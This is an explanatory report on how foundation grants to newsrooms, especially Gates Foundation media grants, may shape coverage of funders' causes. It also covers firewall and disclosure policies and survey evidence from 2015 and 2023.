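# How philanthropic funding of journalism shapes coverage of the funders' priority causes

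## How foundations pay for news and how the money could change it

Philanthropic funding of journalism is charitable money that pays for news reporting. The largest share comes from foundations, private bodies that give away money from an endowment or a wealthy donor for stated purposes such as better health or cleaner energy. Many foundations also fund research, advocacy and aid for the same purposes. A foundation that buys vaccines may also pay the salaries of reporters who write about vaccines, and one that sponsors research on the dangers of artificial intelligence may also pay for news about those dangers. For about fifteen years, researchers have studied how this funding affects coverage, mainly in the United States and in international news.

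### Why newsrooms turned to foundations

Newsrooms turned to foundations because they lost advertising revenue. According to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023), advertising brought US newspapers $49.4 billion in 2005 and $9.8 billion in 2022. Advertising had covered most of the cost of reporting, and readers' payments rose only slightly over the same years, from $10.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Advertising revenue is still falling, and *A challenging year but signs of progress for local news in 2026* (Dudley, 2026) cites a forecast by the advertising company WPP of $7.8 billion for 2026.

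Newspapers closed as their revenue fell. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that about 5,400 US newspapers survive, 40% fewer than in 2004, and that 238 counties have no local source of news. Closures this year left a five-county stretch of southern Illinois with essentially no local journalism. In October the Illinois Press Foundation used a $100,000 grant to open Southern Illinois Source there, with students and freelancers as its reporters.

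Southern Illinois Source is a nonprofit newsroom. In *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model*, a review of the research, Lincoln (2025) uses that term for an organisation that produces journalism for a purpose other than profit and has tax-exempt status, which allows it to take charitable gifts. The main American network of such newsrooms is the Institute for Nonprofit News. Its roughly 400 digital members took in more than $750 million in 2025. According to Holcomb (2026), in *Revenue & Expenses*, foundations supplied 48% of that money, individual donors 33%, and advertising, subscriptions, events and other earnings 17%.

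Foundations have replaced very little of the advertising revenue that newspapers lost. Poynter (2026) reported that nonprofit newsrooms' 2024 revenue was about 1% of what newspapers had earned twenty years before, and Fortune (2025) noted that new digital sites, often with philanthropic backing, were not opening fast enough to make up for the closures. But foundations matter a great deal to the newsrooms that depend on them, and demand for their grants is growing. INN's *Nonprofit news outlets faced headwinds in 2025* (2026) describes charities of many kinds asking philanthropy to cover gaps in federal funding. Public broadcasters, which also lost federal money, avoided widespread closures partly through philanthropic gifts, Paul Farhi reported for Poynter in October 2026.

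Foundations give some of the money through intermediaries, organisations that pass it on to newsrooms or reporters. Press Forward, a pooled fund with more than 20 founding contributors, offered $100,000 each to over 100 local newsrooms in its first open call. Report for America places reporters in local newsrooms and pays part of their salaries. Intermediaries also help commercial newspapers, since some charitable funds can legally pay a for-profit company only through an intermediary. Intermediaries put some distance between the original donor and the reporter, and they can make the donor harder for readers to trace.

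### The forms the money takes

NORC's *Media Impact Funders and The Lenfest Institute for Journalism Survey* (2023) gives the most complete account of what journalism funders pay for. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, invited 563 American grant-makers and heard from 129 that fund journalism. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe only the funders that responded. Funders of journalism also paid for the survey.

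A newsroom can spend a general support grant on anything it does, from court reporting to paying the electricity bill. In the year before the survey, 57% of the funders gave general support and 77% gave grants for projects. A topic grant pays only for reporting on a named subject, and 74% of the funders said they funded journalism on specific topics or problems.

Foundations can fund coverage of a broad topic or a narrow one. The American Press Institute's *How specific are funders about the content they want to finance?*, on an earlier survey from 2015, separates grants into those for a general subject such as the environment, those for a narrower issue such as fracking, and those for a single investigation or series. Around six in ten funders gave each of these three kinds. The breadth of a grant matters to editors because a reporter with a broad subject still chooses the stories. When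 funders offer money for a particular project, ProPublica, the investigative nonprofit, has regularly asked them to fund a whole beat instead.

A large grant can pay for a funded desk, a newsroom team of reporters and editors whose wages come wholly or partly from grants. CJR's *For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential* recounts that The New York Times took money from three foundations for Headway, its initiative on social problems. A newsroom placement is smaller, with one reporter working under the newsroom's editors while an outside body such as Report for America pays all or part of the salary.

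Nearly half of the funders also paid for training, fellowships, conferences or research. This money can steer reporters towards a subject, even though it doesn't pay for particular stories. For example, the Gates Foundation, which funds global health and development, granted Harvard $1 million for fellowships in global health reporting (Bunce, 2016, *Foundation Funding and International News*).

### One topic grant, from first conversation to renewal

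A local nonprofit newsroom with no education reporter might seek money from a foundation in the same city that pays for tutoring. *The State of Philanthropic Giving for Journalism* (Benz, Preston and Rosenstiel, 2023) recommends such funders to newsrooms, even if the funders have no journalism programme. The newsroom's fundraiser, or its editor if it has no fundraiser, would arrange a meeting. Under guidelines that the American Press Institute drew up with news and philanthropy leaders in 2016, the newsroom should start any conversation about the journalism it wants to do. But funders sometimes raise the subject first, and nearly four in ten nonprofit newsrooms have been offered money for specific stories or an investigation, according to *Journalism and Philanthropy* (Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2023), the main report on the NORC survey.

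The newsroom then writes a letter of inquiry and, if the foundation is interested, a full proposal. APTS, the public television stations' association, describes this two-step procedure for a Press Forward call. Some funders ask at this point what the reporting is meant to achieve. A Gates-funded programme for development reporting told applicants, in a passage Bunce quotes, "Your project must have a goal", and gave a change in the law as one example. An editor who answers such a question commits the newsroom to a view of the problem before anyone has reported on it.

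If the foundation agrees, it sends the money, typically less than $250,000, and the newsroom hires its reporter. Rules known as a firewall should then keep those who give or raise money out of editorial decisions. Most funders told NORC that they never see the stories before publication, but 59% ask for regular financial reports. Bunce also describes growing pressure for impact reporting, in which grantees send funders evidence of real-world results. For an education reporter, that evidence might be a school board reversing a decision after a story.

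More than half of the funders said that most of their journalism grants lead to another grant to the same recipient, so a newsroom has good reason to think about the second grant while it is spending the first. Other grants are not renewed. In interviews that Nieman Lab (2020) published, a foundation employee said that the foundation warns newsrooms from the start that it will not support them indefinitely, because its job is to look for new models. If that happened to the newsroom in the example, it would have to find other funding for its education reporter or lose the beat.

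### What an advertiser wants and what a foundation wants

A car dealer buys a page in a newspaper because its journalism attracts readers who might buy a car. The dealer seldom has a view on what the paper should print about schools. In Lincoln's summary, the media scholar Magda Konieczna argues that advertisers have supported journalism almost inadvertently, while foundations pay for it because of what it does and want it to affect society.

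Asked for their main reason for funding journalism, 45% of the funders in the NORC survey chose strengthening a free press and educating the public, whatever the reporting found. Another 20% chose advancing their own strategic agenda, and 20% said both equally, so for two funders in five their own agenda mattered at least as much as the press. Benz and colleagues quote one of them as paying for stories in order to "change hearts, minds, and policies".

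A newspaper with hundreds of advertisers could risk offending one. Preston and colleagues point out that most nonprofit newsrooms, by contrast, are small and depend heavily on philanthropy, and that the risk of funder influence rises when they lack a mix of funders.

Sharene Azmi of INN told CJR that worries about donors repeat old worries about advertisers. The comparison is partly fair, since any newsroom may be tempted to go easy on whoever pays it. But it fails for routine coverage, because a health foundation may care whether a paper writes about malaria and how it explains the disease, while few advertisers care about either.

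### Four possible effects on coverage

Funding may simply lead to more stories on the funded subject. About one in five nonprofit newsrooms told NORC they had increased coverage of topics they knew to be important to a funder. Bunce credits the Gates Foundation with making health, and neglected diseases in particular, more visible in development news, a field that commercial outlets had largely ignored. The added coverage may well be a public good. When a reporter exposes a failing clinic, patients who never bought the paper benefit, so sales and advertising alone tend to pay for too little such reporting.

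Framing, meaning what a story treats as the problem, the cause and the remedy, is harder to judge. Two reporters in the same district could both write accurate stories, one about mosquito nets and the other about a health ministry that cannot pay its nurses. Critics whom Bunce cites say that the Gates Foundation prefers technical remedies and neglects weak public health systems. In 2012 the foundation invited proposals under the title "Aid is working: Tell the world", which gave applicants a conclusion that reporters would normally have to investigate. Bunce describes such open pressure as unusual and says journalists are more likely to absorb a funder's outlook without any instruction.

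A grant might also reduce coverage of other subjects. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright found, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, that nonprofit international outlets may give less room to issues outside their funders' themes. The effect depends largely on whether the grant pays for an additional reporter or the newsroom reassigns an existing one, and on whether the grant covers the full cost of the work. Benz and colleagues warn newsrooms to pause when a funder wants only new staff for a project, because this can cost a newsroom money if its core operations are short of funds. Jessica Huseman, editorial director of the election newsroom Votebeat, told CJR that many nonprofits take on so many outside projects that they lose sight of why they began.

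The last possible effect of funding is that journalists avoid covering the funder or cover it more gently. Sarah Boseley, then health editor of the Guardian, whose development pages the Gates Foundation supported, said she had once or twice held back from covering the foundation because she expected the stories to be favourable and did not want to seem to be doing it a favour. Other Guardian journalists criticised the foundation, and the paper campaigned for it to sell its fossil-fuel investments. Bunce, who reports both Boseley's account and the criticism, wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet shown systematically that funded journalists hold back from criticising the foundation.

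Even so, the newsroom has a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone yields to it, because it owes its readers a fair account of a powerful institution whose money it needs. In the NORC survey, 57% of funders pay for journalism on issues where they are also trying to change policy, opinion or behaviour. Disclosing who paid for an extra story about malaria helps readers judge it, but they have no way to examine a story about the funder that an editor decided not to run.

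### Selection and the counterfactual

If a newspaper with a grant from a climate foundation writes more about climate than its rivals do, and describes the problem much as the foundation does, the grant may have influenced the coverage. But the newspaper may have written that way for years, and the foundation may have chosen it for that reason.

Selection is the funder's choice of outlets and reporters who already share its interests. Votebeat, for example, covers voting and elections, and Huseman says that donors "know what they're getting when they give us money." A foundation that wants more reporting on elections will find Votebeat attractive, and the two will have agreed that the subject is important before any money changes hands. Funders and outlets may also be responding to the same events, as when an epidemic sends reporters and health foundations to the same country.

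To tell whether a grant influenced coverage, one needs to know what the outlet would have published without it. In the 2015 survey, 74% of the nonprofit newsrooms that had accepted money for a specific project said the project was already on their list, the American Press Institute reported. If a grant pays for a series on school lunches that an editor had already scheduled and budgeted for, the lunch coverage stays the same and the newsroom has money to spend on something else. But most newsrooms have more projects on their lists than they can afford, and if the series would otherwise have waited three years, the grant changed what readers saw this year. The 74% figure also comes from only 31 newsrooms, each judging its own conduct.

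Foundations can still affect the news when they choose outlets that already share their outlook. Newsrooms know what foundations like and can change in advance to suit them. Research that Lincoln reviews found publishers increasingly willing to try editorial experiments because they knew funders wanted them. And if foundations keep like-minded outlets open while others close, the public gets a different mix of news even if no reporter changes how they cover a story.

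Researchers have used several kinds of evidence to study this problem. Grant records show which subjects and outlets receive the money, but not what the outlets publish with it. Written policies and surveys show the rules that newsrooms and funders say they follow. Interviews with journalists and funders reveal pressures that no policy mentions, but only those that people remember and are willing to discuss. Disputed grants leave behind letters, contracts and public apologies, but these cover only the cases that somebody noticed. Content analysis, the systematic coding of published stories by subject, tone, sources or framing, measures the coverage itself, but Lincoln still found little of it in 2025. Natural experiments, in which money from advertisers, governments or corporate donors rises or falls for reasons unrelated to the coverage, come closest to showing what coverage would have been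 without the money, although the payers are not foundations. Audience studies test whether readers know who paid and whether knowing changes their trust.

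## Grant records: which subjects and outlets get the money

American foundations list their grants in their tax filings, and a few also publish their own databases. Researchers' totals from these records depend heavily on what they count as journalism.

### US grants from 2010 to 2015

*Funding the News* (Nisbet, Wihbey and colleagues, 2018) is the fullest count of these grants, but its data are now more than ten years old. The researchers started with 82,308 media and journalism grants in the database of the Foundation Center, a research organisation that collects tax filings and foundations' own reports. They removed duplicates, grants to organisations outside the United States, and grants for such things as film festivals, libraries and advocacy groups' publicity. That left 32,422 grants from 6,568 foundations, worth $1.8 billion. Nisbet sorted them by type of recipient and by subject,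 using each grant's short description and the recipient's website, and Wihbey checked about a tenth of them. Two foundations that fund journalism, Heising-Simons and Barr, supported the study.

| What the grants supported | Amount, 2010–2015 | Share of all the money | Share going to the 25 largest recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public radio and television | $796m | 44% | 72% |
| Journalism schools and museums | $369m | 21% | – |
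| National news nonprofits | $216m | 12% | 81% |
| Training, fellowships, awards and associations | $122m | 7% | – |
| Nonprofit magazines | $81m | 5% | 99% |
| Local and state news nonprofits | $80m | 5% | 66% |
| Research, technology and legal help | $77m | 4% | – |
| University-based newsrooms | $36m | 2% | 92% |

Much of the $1.8 billion had little to do with reporting. General support made up 41% of the public media money, and stations could spend it on music or drama as well as news. Sesame Workshop, the producer of *Sesame Street*, was among the ten largest public media recipients. One foundation, the Freedom Forum, gave nearly a tenth of the total, almost all of it to its own journalism museum, the Newseum. National, local and university newsrooms, most of them new and digital, received a total of $331 million over six years.

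Grants were concentrated in a few outlets. The Center for Public Integrity, ProPublica, the Sunlight Foundation and the Center for Investigative Reporting together received about $90 million, or two-fifths of the money for national nonprofits. Nonprofits in ten states received 82% of the local money, and the Knight Foundation supplied a fifth of it. Some of the people Nisbet and colleagues interviewed blamed this concentration on "pack philanthropy", in which foundations follow one another to the same few newsrooms. Others said those newsrooms received more because they had done better than the rest. The grant totals are consistent with both explanations.

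About a quarter of the money for national nonprofits went to coverage of particular subjects. Outlets that cover only one subject received $34.2 million, and foundations gave another $17.5 million for particular beats at other outlets. Environment and energy coverage received more than a third of this subject funding, most of it through Grist, an environmental news site. Among local and state nonprofits, health and the environment accounted for nearly two-thirds of subject funding. Local outlets serving ethnic minorities received no more than 2% of local funding.

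Inside Philanthropy's *Big Grants for Topic-Specific Journalism Bring Opportunity, Concerns Over Independence* cites the study as showing that foundations tied only 8% of their journalism support to specific beats. That understates the share, because the 8% is the $17.5 million divided by grants to national nonprofits. It leaves out single-subject outlets and all topic grants to public broadcasters and local newsrooms. Public broadcasters alone received $80.9 million for reporting on specific subjects, slightly more than local and state nonprofits received in total.

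Topic grants to public broadcasters were also much larger on average than grants for general support. The 399 topic grants averaged about $203,000, while the 16,589 general grants averaged about $20,000. Nisbet and colleagues put a journalist's pay and benefits at $75,000 a year, so the average topic grant would employ a reporter for more than two and a half years, and the average general grant for about three months. Many of the general grants were probably small gifts from local donors, so the averages don't show that any one foundation paid more when it could choose the subject. But they suggest why a station that wanted to hire might look for a topic grant.

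### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Foundations now give newsrooms far more than they used to. Members of the Institute for Nonprofit News got 48% of their revenue from foundations in 2025, or roughly $360 million. That is more than Nisbet and colleagues found for national, local and university newsrooms over six years. For the 2025 figure, Holcomb surveyed newsrooms across North America about their income and estimated it for 29 that gave no figures, while Nisbet and colleagues added up grants. The gap is too large for this difference in method to explain all of it.

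The money is still concentrated. The median member received about $200,000 from foundations, so the better-funded half of the 412 newsrooms must have received nearly nine-tenths of the total, if not more. Outlets that get at least two-thirds of their revenue from foundations are disproportionately national or global, and 38% of them say their main purpose is to serve communities of colour, compared with 8% of outlets that get less than a third of their revenue from foundations.

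Press Forward is the largest recent effort to fund local news. It began in September 2023 with commitments of at least $500 million over five years, and its funders had invested at least $405 million after two years, according to Press Forward's *Two Years of Catalytic Support for Local News* (2025). Much of this money was not tied to a particular subject. The first open call awarded grants to 205 small outlets, about twice as many as planned, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Press Forward awards $20 million to 205 local news outlets* describes most of the grants as general operating support.

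Media Impact Funders, an association of grant-makers, gives a far larger figure of more than $40 billion for donors' spending on media worldwide since 2009. That total includes documentaries and other media projects as well as newsrooms, so it doesn't show how much foundations spend on news.

These newer totals are not broken down by subject, so finding out which subjects get the money requires reading individual grants. The Gates Foundation, which funds a lot of reporting on its own causes, makes this fairly easy.

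### The Gates Foundation's grants to newsrooms

The Gates Foundation's public database goes back to 1994. Each grant has its own page, which lists the recipient, the date, the amount, the length in months and a sentence on the grant's purpose.

Inside Philanthropy searched the database for 2020 and 2021 and found $48 million in commitments to 44 journalism organisations, mostly spread over several years. Only one grant was for general support. The five largest grants, to the European Journalism Centre, NPR, CNN, The Guardian and Der Spiegel, made up nearly two-fifths of the money. A longer tally by the journalist Tim Schwab reached more than $250 million by June 2020.

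Some other large funders of journalism behave differently. Inside Philanthropy found that none of the Knight Foundation's grants from the same two years were reserved for coverage of its other priorities, such as the arts. It also found no MacArthur Foundation grants for coverage of that foundation's four main causes. The Gates Foundation is therefore not representative of journalism funders in general, but it isn't the only one that pays for coverage of a particular cause. Five funders gave the Associated Press $8 million for climate reporting.

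The Gates Foundation has paid for global health coverage at NPR, the American public radio network, since at least 2002. Its grant record *National Public Radio, Inc* (2002) lists $807,800 over 36 months "to support media coverage of global health issues". In 2016 it gave NPR $2 million for one year to sustain two desks, one for education and one for global health and development (Gates Foundation, 2016). The grant that Inside Philanthropy counted was for $4 million over 35 months.

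The Gates Foundation gave the Spanish newspaper El País $1.97 million over 38 months to engage readers on "priority topics" connected with the UN's development goals, according to the foundation's *Ediciones El País, S.L* (2013). It later gave the paper $1.2 million over 35 months to support coverage of development and global health in Africa by the paper's Planeta Futuro section, according to the foundation's *Ediciones El País, S.L* (2022).

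In September 2020, the Gates Foundation granted the Guardian $3.5 million over 36 months. The foundation's *Guardian News & Media Ltd* (2020) lists the purpose as "regular reporting on global health and development topics" in the paper's Global Development section. This wording specifies the subject but not the conclusions. A report that a vaccination campaign had failed would qualify, as would a report that one had succeeded or an investigation of the foundation's own malaria programme, but an investigation of housing in Manchester would not.

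### Purpose lines that go beyond a subject

Some other grant descriptions give more detail about the kind of story the foundation hoped for. Der Spiegel, the German news magazine, received $2.9 million over 41 months to report on social divides around the world and "to convey an understanding of ...", according to the Gates Foundation's *DER SPIEGEL GmbH & Co. KG* (2021). The Gates Foundation's *The Daily Telegraph* (2022) describes a grant of $2.4 million over 36 months for "independent journalism" that would raise awareness of global health security and "engage audiences in solutions". Bhekisisa, a South African health news organisation, received $2.7 million over 58 months for "solutions-oriented coverage", according to the Gates Foundation's *Bhekisisa Development Media NPC* (2021).

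None of these lines names a solution, so a Spiegel reporter could write about land reform, cash payments to the poor or foreign aid. But the wording favours stories in which the problem has a remedy that readers should learn about. An article concluding that nobody knows how to close a particular divide would fit the description less well.

Other grant records describe an intended effect on the audience. In 2007 the Gates Foundation gave Public Radio International, an American programme maker, $2.5 million over 39 months. The foundation's *Public Radio International* (2007) states the aim as "to elevate the prominence" of global health and development in the US news agenda. In August 2023, after its 2020 award to The Guardian, the foundation committed $3.6 million over 37 months to theguardian.org, an organisation in Washington, to keep the newspaper's Global Development section running.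 According to the foundation's *theguardian.org* (2023), the money would also continue the section's "positive influence on priority audiences on key foundation strategic topics".

This purpose line does more than name a subject. On a plain reading, the foundation renewed its support partly because it thought the section's journalism had helped the foundation's strategy. That doesn't show that anyone told The Guardian what to write. A purpose line is a one-sentence summary in a database, and the section's reporters may never have seen it. The Gates Foundation's *Global Media Partnerships* states that news organisations need not cover the foundation or its strategies, or take particular positions. A foundation could keep that promise in full and still select which journalism to support by renewing the grants whose results it liked.

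Several of the foundation's more recent media grants went to organisations that train or support journalists, and reporting is often one of several aims. In November 2024, the International Center for Journalists received just over $1 million for 11 months. The Gates Foundation's *International Center for Journalists, Inc* (2024) lists "advocacy" first among the grant's purposes, ahead of in-depth reporting on global health in Kenya. The Gates Foundation's *fraycollege* (2024) records a grant made a month later, of $220,865 over 15 months, to revitalise health and development coverage in Africa.

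In August 2025 the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg received $119,986 over 13 months to strengthen health reporting. According to the Gates Foundation's *University of the Witwatersrand* (2025), the work should also "contribute to calls for better public health development across Africa". In October 2025 Baraza Media Lab in Nairobi received $300,000 over 24 months. The Gates Foundation's *Baraza Media Lab* (2025) lists the purpose as strengthening gender equality in Kenya through public engagement and better communication on policy. It doesn't mention reporting, so researchers might disagree about whether to count it as a journalism grant.

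### What the records miss

Such choices can change a total considerably. Nisbet and colleagues counted the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, as a national news nonprofit, and it accounts for a tenth of the money in that category. The Foundation Center also needs about two years to gather a year's grants, so their 2018 report had to stop at 2015.

Grant records omit some of the money that funders spend on journalism. The Gates Foundation's *Committed grants* states that its database leaves out contracts and programme-related investments, and refers readers to the foundation's tax filings for the definitive list of grants. KFF, a health foundation, spent $27 million on its own news service, Kaiser Health News, between 2010 and 2015. It paid another $4 million, through contracts and collaborations, for health coverage at NPR, the Texas Tribune and nine regional newspapers.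 Nisbet and colleagues report these sums but could not include them in their count of grants.

Intermediaries cause a different problem, because the record of the original grant often names them but not the newsrooms they fund. In 2020 the Gates Foundation gave the Institute for Nonprofit News $300,021 for a year of local coverage of higher education, but its grant record, *Institute for Nonprofit News* (2020), doesn't name the newsrooms that would do the reporting. The Ford Foundation also gave the Chicago Reporter $625,000 to pass on to small education newsrooms in seven other states. According to Press Forward's *Impact Report* (2026), $230 million has gone to journalism support organisations, some of which make their own grants to newsrooms.

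Grant records don't identify people who give through donor-advised funds. These donors give money to a charity that manages the fund, and later recommend which organisations should receive it. The databases list the grants under the charity's name. Vanguard Charitable, which runs such funds, appears in Nisbet and colleagues' list with 203 grants worth $14.5 million. Readers can't tell from the list whether the donors had causes of their own.

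Even a complete set of grant records would not describe the journalism the grants funded. The entry for The Guardian's 2020 grant, for example, lists the amount given for three years of reporting, but not the number of articles or their conclusions.

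## Firewall policies: what they say and how far they are followed

Newsrooms that take grants usually promise readers that funders have no say over the stories. Many American nonprofits take the wording of this promise from the *Sample Editorial Independence Policy* of the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN). An archived INN page describes adopting the policy as "entirely optional". INN's *Membership Standards* now require members to post an editorial independence policy, and many foundations use those standards to decide which newsrooms qualify for grants.

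### The standard policy, clause by clause

A newsroom that adopts the policy claims "full authority over editorial content" and promises a firewall between its coverage decisions and all its sources of revenue. It also states that accepting money doesn't mean endorsing a donor's products, services or opinions. If a foundation that pays for education reporting asked for a story praising its tutoring programme, the editor could cite the policy and refuse.

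The policy doesn't specify who may speak to funders, so each newsroom decides. Jessica Huseman told CJR that Votebeat's reporters do not talk to funders, attend fundraising events or suggest possible donors. Funders can still ask for webinars on elections, which reporters and editors may have to give. The separation is harder in small newsrooms, where the same person may edit the stories and raise the money. Huseman made Votebeat's fundraising calls herself until it had a development director. Nearly half of the nonprofits that NORC surveyed in 2023 had fewer than five full-time journalists.

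The newsroom also promises to "cede no right of review or influence of editorial content", so a funder can't insist on reading a draft. But an editor could arguably send one as a courtesy, and let the funder comment on it, without ceding any right. The same clause stops funders from distributing stories without permission, for instance in a lobbying campaign.

INN's policy allows donors to fund particular topics, provided the newsroom controls the coverage. This seems to conflict with another INN standard, that newsrooms should put their policy in grant agreements so that donors know they have no input on "what news is covered or how it is reported". A donor who pays for a reporter to cover only schools has had some input on what news the paper covers. INN presumably means that the donor can't choose among the possible stories about schools.

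Some newsrooms have changed what the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN) policy says about gifts for coverage of particular topics. *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, from Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn scientific papers, follows INN's text but omits the sentence on these gifts. The Badger Project's *Guiding principles for our nonprofit newsroom* commits its staff to review any money offered for a beat or an issue, especially when the funder has an interest in the related policy.

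Under the final clause, on disclosure, members name every donor who gives $5,000 or more in a year. *Charting new ground* (Rosenstiel, Buzenberg and colleagues, 2016), based on a 2015 survey of funders and newsrooms, gave INN's threshold at the time as $1,000. The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit that covers state politics, still names donors who give $1,000 or more and takes no anonymous gifts. Its former chief executive, Evan Smith, told CJR that it had turned down $50,000 from a donor who wanted to stay anonymous.

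INN's policy requires newsrooms to publish donors' names but not the amounts or purposes of their gifts, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a foundation on a donor page gave $5,000 towards the rent or $500,000 for a climate desk. In an essay for the 2015 study, Richard Tofel, then president of ProPublica, argued that newsrooms should publish the size of all large gifts, because otherwise nobody can judge whether they are resisting donors' pressure. Public Media Integrity, which sets out standards for public broadcasters, recommends that stations consider publishing the amount of a programme grant and what the contract obliges them to do.

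Newsrooms may also keep some donors anonymous. INN generally limits anonymous donations to 15% of annual revenue and recommends using them only for general support, so that an anonymous donor can't pay for coverage of a chosen subject. For a newsroom with annual revenue of $500,000, the limit would be $75,000, roughly the cost of one reporter.

INN trusts disclosure more than firewalls. It concedes that the public can't know whether a firewall blocks influence "or how porous it may be", and it rejects the idea that journalists can only be ethical if they don't know who pays them. INN thinks readers who know the funders can decide for themselves, though this assumes that they look at donor lists and can draw sensible conclusions from them.

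### What funders and intermediaries promise

The Gates Foundation's principles for media grants require both sides to be open about the money and commit to editorial independence, and the outlet to report factually. Its assurance that grantees need not cover the foundation or take particular positions is more explicit than INN's general promise of independence. But the principles don't mention drafts, and the foundation fixes the subject beforehand, since the programme exists to expand coverage of global health and development.

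The foundation also pays for public service announcements and television drama meant to change people's behaviour, for example to prevent HIV. It describes this work as distinct from its news grants, but a newsroom that accepts a grant for health reporting may be covering a disease that is also the subject of its funder's persuasion campaign.

The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* covers gifts to an intermediary that supports local newsrooms. Donors must accept the editorial independence of those newsrooms. The organisation generally takes unrestricted gifts but considers restricted ones that fit its strategy, and it refuses money from political parties, elected officials and candidates. It follows INN's $5,000 threshold and 15% limit, and considers anonymity requests only for unrestricted gifts. The policy does not require the local newsrooms to list the project's donors,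 so a reader tracing the money might have to check two donor pages.

The American Press Institute's 2016 guidelines, *As nonprofit funding of news grows*, contain the strictest of these rules. They advise funders not to read stories before publication or try to influence coverage, whether as a condition of the grant or in practice, which closes the gap in INN's wording. They also advise funders to give general support where they can, keep topic grants broad, and avoid being the only backer of a particular story or series. The guidelines tell newsrooms never to accept "directed conclusions" or promise outcomes.

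Eighteen funders, nonprofit media executives and scholars worked on these guidelines, including staff from the Gates, MacArthur and Ford foundations and from INN, according to the American Press Institute. The institute cautioned that the participants' employers had not necessarily approved them in full. Foundations disagreed about grants for specific topics. In an essay that Rosenstiel and colleagues commissioned, Kathy Im and Peter Slevin of the MacArthur Foundation complained that funders were increasingly pushing journalists towards work that suited the funders' interests, and they described MacArthur's move towards general support. Daniel Green of the Gates Foundation also worried about overly specific grants, but he thought good guidelines could protect editors' decisions without making every grant unrestricted.

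### One topic grant under the policy

Suppose the newsroom in the earlier example, which wants an education reporter, has adopted INN's policy, and the foundation that pays for tutoring offers it $150,000 for two years of reporting on schools. Several important decisions come before the policy has any effect. The foundation has chosen education over housing or policing, and it has chosen this newsroom, perhaps over another whose editor doubts that tutoring works. The newsroom can decline, but INN's sample policy gives it no test for when it should. The American Press Institute's guidelines help a little. They recommend that newsrooms have a review process for such money and favor grants for subjects they already cover or have been hoping to cover.

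The firewall covers the main editorial decisions once the reporter starts work. The editor decides whether to assign a story about tutoring, teachers' pay or broken boilers. If the reporter finds that the foundation's tutoring programme hasn't raised test scores, the foundation has no right to read the draft, soften it or block its publication. INN's sample text doesn't mention assignment, though "news coverage decisions" must include it. Some members mention it explicitly. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy* and the *Policies* of The Examination, which covers health, deny supporters any right to "assign, review or edit content".

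The policy has no rule on impact reporting. In 2015, according to Rosenstiel and colleagues, about a third of funders asked for evidence that the public had become more aware of an issue, and about as many looked for a change in public opinion. Half of the nonprofits gave their funders examples of direct results, such as hearings, new laws or criminal charges. Only three of 72 had a policy of refusing to provide any measures. In 2023, NORC asked funders about financial reports but not about impact, so it isn't clear whether these requests have become more common.

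An education reporter who expects a funder to ask for evidence of results has a reason to prefer a story that might lead the school board to pay for tutoring over one that explains why nobody knows what works. The American Press Institute's guidelines only partly address this, because under them newsrooms should not promise results, but funders should explain what would count as success.

After two years the foundation decides whether to renew the grant. It might decline because the stories were dull, its budget had shrunk, or the story about test scores embarrassed it. Neither INN's policy nor the 2016 guidelines limit that choice. The newsroom can also end the relationship, and one nonprofit told the American Press Institute that it had done so after a funder "expressed frustration that we didn't allow them to shape our coverage". But leaving a funder is easier for a newsroom with many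 donors, and two-thirds of the nonprofits surveyed in 2015 got most of their revenue from fewer than ten donors. The Local News Initiative's *Searching for sustainability* (2026) reports that outlets may come to rely less on national foundations and more on local ones, but have not yet learned to operate without philanthropy.

### The surveys of 2015 and 2023

Two surveys asked American funders and newsrooms about these practices. The American Press Institute ran the first between May and November 2015 and heard from 63 funders of news, 94 nonprofits, and 76 commercial outlets that had worked with nonprofits or taken charitable money. NORC ran the second online from 13 April to 21 July 2023 and repeated many of the questions. It heard from 129 funders and from 293 of the 493 nonprofits it invited, including 55 public broadcasters. Of the 540 for-profit companies it invited, 164 replied, and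 138 of those had received philanthropic money or training.

Many respondents skipped questions in 2015, and about a fifth of the nonprofits left each of several questions unanswered. The table's 2015 percentages therefore include only those who answered each question. Few respondents skipped questions in 2023.

| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit newsrooms** | | |
| Funders never see stories before publication | 91% | 92% |
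| A foundation has offered money for a specific investigation or series | 52% | 36% |
| Accepted the money, if offered | 80% | 69% |
| Have a published policy on naming donors | 50% | 68% |
| Name all their donors | 48% | 32% |
| **Funders** | | |
| Never see stories before publication | 52% | 64% |
| Fund news on issues where they also seek change | 65% | 57% |
| Have written rules on their own part in content decisions | 3% | 12% |
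| Require newsrooms to disclose the funding | 32% | 21% |
| Publish the names and amounts of all their news grants | 91% | 57% |

The drop from 65% to 57% in funders who also seek change on the issues they pay newsrooms to cover may not be real. The 2015 figure was 52% if funders who skipped the question are counted, and Preston and colleagues describe the share only as more than half. NORC's later survey also included a larger share of community foundations, which raise and spend money in one area, and a smaller share of private foundations. That change could lower the figure by itself, because three-quarters of the private foundations that fund journalism do so on issues where they also work on policy, compared with 54% of community foundations and a third of family foundations.

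In 2023, 14% of nonprofit newsrooms said their policies required them to decline money for covering an issue on which the funder was trying to change policy or behaviour. Another 10% would take it only as general support, and 23% decided case by case. More than a third said nobody had ever approached them about such a grant. Many funders make these grants, so some of these newsrooms may not have known about their funders' other work.

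Few funders have written rules of their own on their part in content decisions. NORC found that the share with such rules had risen to 12%, but 64% still had none, and 65% didn't require newsrooms to have any. Preston and colleagues conclude that funders and newsrooms still manage these questions largely through personal relationships. A programme officer who respects editors may leave a newsroom alone for years, but the newsroom has little protection if a less careful successor takes over.

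### Funders report more contact than newsrooms do

In 2023, 28% of funders said they saw stories they had paid for before publication, even if very rarely, but only 6% of nonprofit newsrooms said their funders did. Both groups may have answered truthfully. If a foundation with 20 grantees sees one story early, it will answer "very rarely", while 19 of the newsrooms will answer "never". Among nonprofits, NORC surveyed only INN members that had agreed to take part, and these had already accepted INN's standards. The funders may also have been thinking of outlets with looser rules.

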